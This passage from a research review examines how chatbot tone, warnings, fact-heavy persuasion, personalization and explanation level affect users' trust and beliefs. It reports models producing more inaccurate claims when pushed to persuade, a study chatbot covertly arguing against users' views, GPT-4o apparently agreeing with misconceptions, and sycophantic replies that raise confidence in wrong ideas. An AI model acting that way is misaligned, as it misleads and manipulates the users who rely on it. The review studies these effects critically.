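The examples suggest another reason, which is that the tentative and confident answers were worded too similarly. One answer labelled tentative said "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration" and suggested rest and more water. "Probably" is a hedge, but "just" makes the sentence reassuring. An answer labelled confident began "This could be a heart attack" and told the user to call emergency services. The instruction is firm, but "could" expresses doubt about the diagnosis. An AI tool wrote all the exchanges, and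 the researchers did not check whether readers noticed a difference in tone. The study was therefore a weak test of whether hedging reduces trust, and it gives little reason to doubt Wu's finding that hedged answers, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", moved beliefs less.

Participants' comments also suggest that clearer hedges might have had an effect. An analysis that used a language model to sort the comments into themes found that words such as "probably" and "maybe" had made some people less confident in the advice. Nobody checked the analysis against a human reading, so this evidence is tentative.

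In the table, people were more willing to follow the tentative wrong answers than the confident wrong ones. They were also more likely to believe them. For example, 36% agreed that the tentative eye-strain answer was accurate, compared with 11% for a confident answer that told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous". Perhaps a mildly worded mistake seems more reasonable than a blunt one. But the answers concerned different illnesses and made different mistakes, and everyone read them in the same order, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tone.

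### Willingness to follow advice in serious cases

Denecke and Gabarron also compared how confident each answer sounded with how willing people were to follow it. They note that willingness was lower than perceived confidence for serious problems such as a child's fever, and suggest that the risk made people think more carefully. After correction for the number of comparisons, this difference was significant for six answers. Two were right answers about a child's fever, which supports their explanation. But the other four were wrong answers, including those about a rash and heartburn, which are usually the least serious of the five problems.

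For chest pain, which can be the most urgent problem, none of the three answers produced a significant gap between agreement that the chatbot "sounds confident" and willingness to follow its advice. One explanation is that following advice can be the cautious choice. Someone told to call an ambulance has little reason to hold back, even if she distrusts the chatbot. Willingness to follow advice in an emergency therefore depends on the advice as well as on how serious the problem seems. The gap is also hard to interpret on its own, because the two judgments are different and need not have the same average.

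Seven of the 15 answers carried a disclaimer, such as a reminder that the chatbot cannot diagnose. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for answers with a disclaimer and from 41% to about 88% for those without one. The 89% was for the "never dangerous" heartburn advice, which most participants recognized as wrong, so the bad advice may have prompted their caution more than the disclaimer did. The disclaimers also varied in wording and strength. The results are therefore compatible with a modest benefit from a good disclaimer, but they don't justify relying on one.

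### Warnings that lower trust in general

A fuller warning might do more than a standard one-line disclaimer. To test this, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The comparison group saw only the sentence "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the chat window. The other four groups first worked through cards that each named a risk of language models, explained it and gave an example of a poor answer to a health question. Two of these groups saw cards about general risks, and two saw cards about health-specific risks. One group in each pair also received an explanation of how language models work and why the risks arise.

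Everyone then read the same five conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with unedited answers from GPT-5.2. Afterwards they rated their trust in AI assistants for health information using 11 items, each on a five-point scale.

Trust averaged 2.73 among the 384 people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among the 116 who had seen only the standard sentence. Trust was therefore a little under half a standard deviation lower with the cards (d = −0.45). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. The explanations of how language models work had no clear additional effect.

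The researchers had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot, but average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, and the difference was not significant. Many participants wrote that they should be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

### Why lower trust is not always better

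As a rule, lower trust is an improvement only if it falls more for wrong answers than for right ones. What a user needs is discernment, which one can express as a difference:

discernment = average trust in right answers − average trust in wrong answers

A warning that lowers the average ratings of right and wrong answers by the same amount leaves discernment unchanged. In Denecke and Gabarron's study, willingness to follow the advice averaged about 5.1 for right answers and 3.1 for wrong ones. A warning that took half a point off every rating would still leave a gap of about two points.

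Such a warning can also lead people to ignore good advice. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are right, and she follows 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. She acts on 72 pieces of good advice and 8 pieces of bad advice. If a warning lowers both rates to 60%, she acts on 54 good pieces and 6 bad ones, so she avoids two mistakes but gives up 18 benefits. A warning that lowered the rates to 70% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice would be much better, because she would avoid six mistakes and give up nine benefits.

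The indiscriminate warning in this example is still worthwhile if each mistake does more than nine times as much harm as each missed piece of good advice. That could be true of advice on cancer treatment, but it is less likely for tips on sleep. A general fall in trust is also more useful when the chatbot is often wrong.

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues does not show whether the cards helped participants tell right chatbot answers from wrong ones. Nobody sorted the five answers into right and wrong, and participants rated AI assistants in general rather than each answer. Participants' confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot doesn't show this either, because people can feel sure of bad decisions.

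Two results suggest that the fall in trust was partly selective. The cards made people less likely to prefer a chatbot over web search for medical questions and for help in managing a condition, but didn't significantly change their preference for emotional companionship. Trust also fell more among people who did poorly on a two-question quiz about AI, and in the comparison group, these low scorers trusted chatbots the most. The cards may therefore have corrected some misplaced trust, but people can become more careful with medical questions without getting better at recognizing wrong answers.

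*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments from 2025, with 1,223 participants in total, in which a misleading AI-written article affected people's reasoning whether they thought its author was a human or an AI. Warning people beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, and a disclaimer had no effect. Correcting the misinformation afterwards did reduce its influence, but only a warning and a correction together removed it entirely.

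Chatbot answers are harder to correct than published articles. A fact-checker can correct an article once for all its readers, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and usually nobody else sees it. A checking tool would have to examine each answer as it appears and be right more often than the chatbot on the claims it challenges.

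## Fact-filled political arguments and the small effect of user data

People often have a position to defend when they ask a chatbot about politics, unlike many who ask about their health. A long-standing fear is that a machine could overcome their resistance by tailoring its arguments to each voter. This fear spread after widely publicized claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had "microtargeted" voters in the 2016 British referendum on EU membership and the American presidential election that year. A chatbot might target voters better than an advertisement, because it can write a new argument for each person and answer objections.

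*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive on politics. The experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults, many of whom took part more than once. They covered 19 language models and 707 political statements on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and taxation.

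Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, explained the rating in writing and then talked with a model that was under instructions to persuade them. They could stop after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Then they rated the statement again. A control group also gave ratings but had no persuasive conversation, which allows for people who change their rating simply because they have thought about the question for longer:

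effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

If agreement averages 58 in the first group and 50 in the second, the effect is 8 points.

Some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking to it. Conversation moved opinion 2.94 points further than the message with GPT-4o and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5, which the paper reports as 41% and 52% more. (The first percentage doesn't match the message's stated effect of 6.1 points, since 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.) A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

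A nine-minute conversation also contains more text than a short message, so the gain may come partly from extra arguments rather than the exchange itself. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, though its studies were smaller. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed. A single message that addressed a participant's own reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

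### Eight ways of arguing

For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly chose one of eight sets of instructions for the model:

| Strategy | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling story |
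| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree |
| Moral reframing | Connect the stance to the user's core values |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques found in British parliamentary debates |
| Mega | Choose freely among all of the above, or use none |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible |

The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which depend heavily on attention to the individual user, did worse than simply asking the model to be persuasive. These methods may still work well for human canvassers, since people may not believe that a machine is really listening.

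To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers measured information density by having GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Its counts correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others.

Strategies that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, but because there were only eight strategies to compare, its 95% interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.09 to 0.99. The true relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect. The preprint gave a correlation of 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion, with a much narrower interval of 0.23 to 0.38.

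However, the researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to supply facts also tells fewer stories and asks fewer questions, and its messages may be longer. The slope therefore doesn't show that adding one fact to a given conversation would move a reader by 0.30 points. Comparing all the combinations of model, training and instructions gives better support for a link between facts and persuasion. Across those combinations, differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects.

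### Testing the number of claims

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited how much a chatbot could write. Its human rivals included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

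The researchers then limited the AI's responses to about the same length and speed as the debaters'. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had since trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limit changed speed and length as well as the number of claims, but in a model that included both word count and number of claims, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion. The AI used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead. An unusually confident tone therefore doesn't seem to explain its success.

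The slope from the first set of experiments predicts too large a drop in this one. At 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2. Perhaps each extra claim adds less when there are already many. The debaters' training was another weak test of the explanation. Afterwards they made 54% more claims without becoming significantly more persuasive, but that was only 1.6 more claims per conversation, and the predicted gain would be too small for the experiment to detect.

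Costello and colleagues found that an AI using facts and reasoning lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points. In another group, they asked for replies as short as possible, which halved the text and cut the number of claims by about a third, from 26 to 18. Belief still fell by 13.8 points. The study could have missed a modest difference between the groups, but the result suggests that a few relevant facts can lower belief as much as many can.

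### Evidence or a sign of expertise?

Making many claims might persuade people for several reasons. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular reader. Readers may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong or the speaker is an expert, without thinking much about any of the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say that their data on debaters cannot separate these explanations.

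The poor result without facts fits all of these explanations, because a message with no evidence also gives no impression of expertise. The success of the shorter replies counts somewhat against the idea that readers respond to quantity, as does the follow-up to the debater experiments. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the AI's effect would have faded faster than the human persuaders' if the AI had relied more on surface cues. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect.

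Readers' view of the source also matters, at least sometimes. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and a short warning that it was biased against their party reduced persuasion by 28%. But in *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that the same chatbot was either American or Chinese, and the label made no detectable difference to how far their attitudes moved. The 28% reduction doesn't show that people ignored the arguments, because discounting a biased source is reasonable when a reader can't check its claims, and most of the persuasion remained despite the warning. An experiment that added true but irrelevant facts would be a more direct test, since these should impress only readers who count claims instead of weighing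 them.

### More persuasion, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search rate the accuracy of the chatbots' claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The information prompt lowered this share in the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

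Changes to the models showed a similar pattern:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Open models, with a second model choosing the reply it predicts will persuade most | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Open models, with further training on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

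The trade-off may not be inevitable, because the last method made models more accurate without any sign of making them less persuasive. False claims also don't seem to persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it did not become more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all their conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims. The errors look more like a by-product of having to keep producing facts, since a model may run out of well-supported ones and continue with doubtful ones.

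The conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive moved opinion by 15.9 points, but they also contained many more inaccurate claims than average. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims, or about seven per conversation, were inaccurate. An average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

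Readers are unlikely to notice inaccurate claims. In the debater experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Newer models may also make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that reused the persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues from the earlier experiments. A newer chatbot made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 previously. The newer model is the most likely reason, although other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

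### What personal data added

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using information about the participant:

- In the first experiment, they added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's instructions.
- In the second, they trained models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal data. The data included the rating and explanation, along with nine other details such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
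- In the second and third, a separate model used the same kinds of data to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies.

Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5-point effect found without personal data. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a fifth of the gain from the information prompt.

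Personal data can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose one argument for a new tram line moves both younger and older readers by 9 points, and another moves both by 6. Knowing a reader's age doesn't help here, because the first argument works better for both groups. If the second argument instead moved older readers by 10 points, using it for them would gain one point. The small effect of personalization suggests that in politics, the most persuasive argument for one person is usually nearly the most persuasive for another.

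The models without personal data could still respond to what participants wrote during the conversation. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to the user. A profile might add more to a one-way message.

### Two results that seemed to favour personalization

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict the finding that user data has a small effect. Its 900 participants had short debates with either GPT-4 or another person, and some of these opponents received demographic data about them. When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than with human opponents. In pairs where GPT-4 and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

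This figure combines the benefit of having personal data with the benefit of being GPT-4 rather than a person. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. The published paper reported a significant difference in that comparison, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced this to a calculation error. They now estimate that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from a 2.9% reduction to a 127.6% increase. The benefit could be large or absent, so the experiment neither contradicts nor confirms the small effect in the much larger British study.

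The 81.2% is easy to misread. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites it as evidence of a "consensus" that personalization is decisive, and describes it as a comparison with a persuader that lacked personal data. All the persuasive models in that experiment used personalized texts, so its results can't show whether personalization is decisive.

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Yazan and colleagues note that personalization seemed to make the arguments more persuasive in three of Lin's experiments, but that this advantage disappeared in a fourth with a proper control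 group.

Personalization may have seemed more persuasive than it was because a chatbot can personalize more when a user reveals more, and people who talk openly may be easier to persuade in any case. Random assignment removes this problem. Argyle and colleagues also compared customized messages with generic ones and found no clear advantage for customization.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI was 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than people, which is effectively no difference. Only one of the seven, Salvi's, used personalization, so we can learn almost nothing about its effect from the average.

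The results also varied more across studies than chance would explain. Together, the type of model, the topic and whether participants could reply accounted for about 82% of the variation, but with only 12 estimates, the close fit may be partly due to chance. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates come from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The average is therefore a poor guide to current models, which beat every group of human persuaders in the debater experiments.

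### From paid conversations to ordinary use

All of these experiments guaranteed a political conversation. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin's participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects may not carry over to real politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether they do in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 registered American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began.

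For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used the same chatbot without these instructions, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have had an effect of 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion an effect of 1 point, which is not significantly different from zero.

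The chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to everyone. This rarity only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still just 0.068 standard deviations. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Short mentions can include few claims, so their weak effect is consistent with the information-density explanation.

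The comparison is also uneven because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income within 24 hours of that survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations. These people were not a random group, but the figure suggests that some of the gap exists because the effect of the hidden arguments faded.

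A more determined company could make its chatbot argue harder or train a model specifically to persuade. But even these restrained instructions made participants rate the chatbot as more biased and less willing to keep using it. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, so they would expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue.

The survey experiments are closer to a user asking a political question and wanting a full answer than to hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. People who raise politics themselves are probably more politically engaged than most, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

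## Explanations matched to the user's level of understanding

Giving a chatbot personal data such as the user's age and party made it little more persuasive about politics. How much the user already understands could matter more, because an explanation she can't follow gives her no good reason to change her mind. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tests this idea most directly, with three experiments on whether conversations with GPT-4o could correct mistaken beliefs about investing.

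The participants were Americans aged 25 to 65 with full-time jobs. They rated their agreement with ten statements from −100 to 100, without being told that all ten were common misconceptions. One was that trading costs nothing if the broker charges no commission, and another was that better-run companies are always better stocks to buy. Participants then explained in writing why they found their highest-rated statement compelling, and the explanation became their first message to the chatbot. GPT-4o had instructions to persuade them of the opposite, along with supporting arguments that the researchers had collected from finance professors. After the conversation, participants rated the statement again:

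correction = belief before − belief after

A move from 60 to 40 is a correction of 20, and a move from 60 to 80 is a correction of −20. Halving corrections on this 200-point scale makes them comparable with results on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Answers at, above and below the user's level

In the third experiment, participants first placed themselves in one of seven bands of financial knowledge, from far below most investors to among the most knowledgeable. The matched chatbot wrote for the user's own band. It could discuss low-cost index funds with an average investor, for example, and the mathematics of option pricing with the most knowledgeable. The above-level chatbot used graduate-level finance with everyone. The below-level chatbot used only language a middle-school pupil would understand, and its instructions banned all financial terms, including "stocks", "market" and "investment".

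| Chatbot's answers | Average correction | Participants kept in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the user's level | 54.4 | 97 of 222 (44%) |
| Above the user's level | 66.9 | 92 of 130 (71%) |
| Below the user's level | 25.7 | 100 of 125 (80%) |

Below-level answers corrected beliefs by 28.65 points less than matched ones (95% interval roughly 14 to 43). Above-level answers did not differ reliably from matched ones, and their true effect could be anywhere from about 4 points weaker to 29 points stronger. Initial beliefs averaged about 54, so the matched chatbot left people roughly neutral, while the below-level chatbot left them still inclined to believe the misconception.

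Answers pitched below the user's level were the least persuasive, but only people in the top four bands could receive them, because Ross and colleagues required a gap of at least three bands between the user and a mismatched chatbot. The result therefore suggests that oversimplifying an argument weakens it for people who already know a fair amount. For a beginner, a very simple answer is the matched one, and the published results don't separate beginners from the rest of the matched group. Finding out what works best for beginners would require comparing simple and technical answers among beginners alone.

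The experiment also had no group with an ordinary, untailored chatbot. The nearest comparison is the second experiment, where the persuasive chatbot used simple language suited to an average person, whatever the user's level. The published coefficients imply that it corrected beliefs by about 59 points, slightly more than the matched chatbot did. This comparison is rough because the samples were different, but it gives no sign that matching works better than using one reasonably plain style for everyone.

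### Did below-level answers cost the chatbot its credibility?

Ross and colleagues think that people who get an answer below their level may decide that the chatbot knows less than they do and give its argument less weight. Someone who knows what an index fund is, for example, may react this way if she is told only not to put all her eggs in one basket. Participants' ratings fit this account, as people who received below-level answers found the chatbot less competent, less convincing and less useful than people in either of the other groups did. Communication accommodation theory predicts a similar reaction to speakers who simplify too much.

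However, participants gave these ratings after the conversation, when those who had changed their minds had a reason to call the argument convincing. The change of mind could therefore have affected the ratings, rather than the reverse.

The answers written below the user's level may also have contained weaker arguments. One of the ten misconceptions was that funds whose managers pick stocks tend to earn higher returns. To argue against it without financial terms, the chatbot would have to write something like "paying someone to choose for you costs money, and they often choose badly". An experienced investor could reasonably want a stronger argument than that, even from a source she respected.

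People who received above-level answers rated the chatbot about as competent and convincing as the matched group did, even though a beginner can't have followed much of an argument about "convexity" or the "variance risk premium". Ross and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out, because technical language is hard to understand but also signals expertise. If so, some participants changed their minds without knowing why the misconception was wrong, which would be persuasion by the peripheral route. Oddly, the matched group reported feeling more intellectually challenged than the above-level group, perhaps because people who can't follow an argument stop trying.

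In the first experiment, 239 participants discussed their strongest misconception and their strongest opinion on a neutral matter, such as whether cats are better pets than dogs. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, and the correction was still present ten days later among the 114 people who returned. After adjustment for initial beliefs, participants who rated their financial knowledge below average shifted about 23 points more than those who rated it above average. They also found the chatbot more credible, which accounted for about a third of the link between knowledge and correction in a statistical analysis.

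This chatbot, too, used simple language with everyone, so it may have sounded about right to beginners and too basic to experienced investors. But people who know little about a subject also have fewer reasons to hold on to their opinions about it, so it can be sensible for them to learn more from a good argument, even if they find the source no more credible than others do.

Costello and colleagues measured trust in AI before the conversation, so being persuaded could not have raised the ratings. They ran three experiments on conspiracy theories, with 2,594 participants in the pooled analysis. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a further 2.1-point fall in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the conversation still lowered belief by 10.7 points. Trust in the source seems to make a correction more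 effective, but a good argument can work without much trust.

### Who was left in the comparison

The 28.65-point gap is less reliable than its statistical significance suggests, because Ross and colleagues excluded very different shares of the three groups. They kept only participants who sent at least three messages that a language model judged relevant. This rule removed 117 people from the matched group, 33 from the above-level group and 19 from the below-level group.

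Excluding people because of what they do during the conversation can undo the benefit of random assignment. The 54-point figure could be too high if the people who kept talking to the matched chatbot were unusually interested and open to its arguments. It could be too low if the chatbot convinced some people so quickly that they had nothing more to say.

By a rough calculation, the gap between matched and below-level answers would shrink from about 29 points to 16 if the people removed by the rule had shifted half as far as those who stayed in the same group, and to 3 if they had not shifted at all. The second assumption is extreme, but analyzing everyone who started a conversation would have made both assumptions unnecessary.

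The three-band rule also meant that the below-level chatbot had more knowledgeable users and the above-level chatbot had less knowledgeable ones. In the first experiment, each extra band of knowledge was associated with about 6 points less correction. If the below-level group averaged one and a half bands above the matched group, that difference alone would predict a gap in correction of about 9 points. This imbalance could also have made the above-level answers look better than they were. The published analysis adjusts for initial beliefs but not for knowledge.

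Answers pitched below a user's level may well be less persuasive, since people rated them much worse. But the experiment can't establish how much less persuasive they are, and it provides little evidence about mild mismatches. The researchers told both mismatched chatbots to make the mismatch obvious and jarring, while a chatbot that misjudges a real user would usually be only a little too simple or too technical.

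### Easy text and false claims

The chatbot always argued for a true claim, so applying these results to false ones is an inference. A knowledgeable user might reject a false argument pitched at her level because she can follow it well enough to find the mistake. Beginners are less able to check what they read, and research on science writing suggests that simple language can make them more trusting.

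In an experiment reported in *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025), 179 people watched animated summaries of four scientific studies, in either plain language or the language of a journal abstract. People who watched the plain versions said they understood them better, found the studies more credible, and were more confident that they could evaluate the studies themselves. Psychologists call this the easiness effect. A video intended to counteract it made no difference.

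Salzmann and colleagues also review an experiment with false but plausible scientific claims. Easy texts were more persuasive than difficult ones, even when a label warned readers that independent fact-checkers disputed the content. The label did make people more sceptical.

Two differences may explain why the below-level chatbot did poorly despite the easiness effect. First, most studies of the effect chose readers who knew little about the topic, so the easy text was at about the right level for them. Second, the chatbot argued against what its users believed. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, gave easy and difficult texts to 43 German students who were convinced that humans are the main cause of climate change. The findings suggested that easy language helped a claim only when the claim agreed with this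 belief.

If the same holds for investing, simple language should not have made the chatbot's corrections more persuasive. That would explain why simplicity didn't help, but not why below-level answers did so much worse than matched ones. The study was also small, and all its participants were on the same side of one issue. The easiness effect also doesn't appear everywhere. In some of the studies that Salzmann and colleagues review, references and details of methods made a text more credible.

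Simple language may therefore help a false claim most when the claim agrees with what a beginner already thinks. None of these studies tested this with a chatbot that adapted to each reader.

Simplifying text can also improve comprehension. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a system, based on Google's Gemini, designed to simplify text while losing as little content as possible. In an experiment with almost 5,000 people, those who read the simplified texts scored 4 percentage points higher on comprehension questions. For medical research papers, the gain was 15 points. The researchers warn that increased confidence is a poor guide to improved comprehension. Someone who reads a simplified paper may understand it better and still overestimate how well she can judge it.

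### Explaining technical terms instead of removing them

The below-level chatbot replaced technical content with everyday language, but a chatbot can also keep the technical content and explain it. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, tested this with 251 people in Britain and the United States who were imagining that they had to buy a laptop. An automated adviser called Cleo asked what they needed and recommended specifications in one of four formats:

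| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Specification only | Consider 8–16 GB of RAM. |
| With a category | The same, plus a note that this is an entry-level to mid-range amount |
| With an explanation | The same specification, plus a sentence saying that RAM helps a laptop handle several tasks at once |
| With both | The specification, the category and the explanation |

Novices reported learning more when they got explanations. Their average rating on a five-point scale was 2.9 with the specification alone, 3.7 with an explanation added, and 4.0 with both an explanation and a category such as "mid-range". Adding only a category did not help, presumably because "mid-range" means little to someone who doesn't know what RAM does. When asked what else they would have liked to know, 60% of novices who saw only specifications mentioned confusion about the technical terms, compared with 34% of those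 who also got both an explanation and a category.

The researchers had expected experts to prefer the bare specifications, but experts' ratings did not differ significantly between the formats. Experts rated the amount of information slightly higher when the specifications came with explanations. Only 30 to 35 experts and about as many novices saw each format, so the study could have missed mild irritation. The explanations were also just one sentence long, which made them easy to skip.

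Schott and colleagues recommend using the fullest format for everyone. Unlike matching, this doesn't require the adviser to guess the user's level, so there is no risk of insulting her by guessing too low. But participants only rated the advice. They weren't tested on what they had learned, and none of them bought a laptop. The effect on trust was also weaker. Novices trusted the version with both additions (3.8) more than the version with categories alone (2.8), but not significantly more than the specification alone (3.4).

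### Discussion without correction

A chatbot that explains things at the right level may still leave a misconception unchanged if it doesn't say that the user is wrong. In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues compared the persuasive chatbot with a neutral one instructed to help users reflect on their belief without changing it in any direction. Other participants wrote down their reasons for the belief without using a chatbot, or did an unrelated task. The researchers counted a belief as entrenched if it became at least five points stronger.

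| Activity | Change in belief compared with the unrelated task | Share of people whose belief became entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | – | 10.8% |
| Writing down reasons | +0.8 (not significant) | 19.6% |
| Talking to the neutral chatbot | +2.4 (not significant) | 27.6% |
| Talking to the persuasive chatbot | −49.1 | 8.3% |

The neutral discussion therefore raised the rate of entrenchment from 10.8% to 27.6%, a larger increase than writing down reasons produced. The increase remained when the researchers varied the movement required to count as entrenchment from 1 to 20 points. The average belief barely changed, which is compatible with this increase. If an extra 17% of people became about 14 points more convinced and everyone else stayed the same, the average would rise by only 2.4 points, too little for this experiment to distinguish from zero. The conversation may have done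 noticeable harm to a minority of users with little effect on the rest.

One possible reason is that a chatbot makes a belief seem reasonable by discussing it without challenging it. GPT-4o may also have agreed with some of its users. When Ross and colleagues asked it to rate each misconception five times, its answers varied, and on average it agreed with several of the misconceptions.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how even a sensible person could become more certain of a wrong idea when a chatbot gives her examples that fit it. Suppose she has to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, and the rule is that the numbers increase. She suspects that it is "consecutive even numbers", and the chatbot gives her 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14. Both sequences fit her idea, so she becomes surer of it, although they fit the true rule equally well. In an online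 experiment with a similar task, a popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth.

Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot must intend to correct a misconception to succeed, meaning that its instructions must tell it to persuade. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the two chatbots differed in other ways. Only the persuasive chatbot had the finance professors' arguments, and apparently only its users had a conversation of several turns.

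Costello and colleagues told one chatbot to inform people about a conspiracy theory rather than persuade them, but let it present facts and counterarguments. Belief in the theory fell by 11.6 points, compared with 10.9 points for a chatbot told to persuade. The experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 6 points, and it tested conspiracy theories rather than financial mistakes. Still, the result suggests that the neutral financial chatbot failed mainly because it offered no counterarguments.

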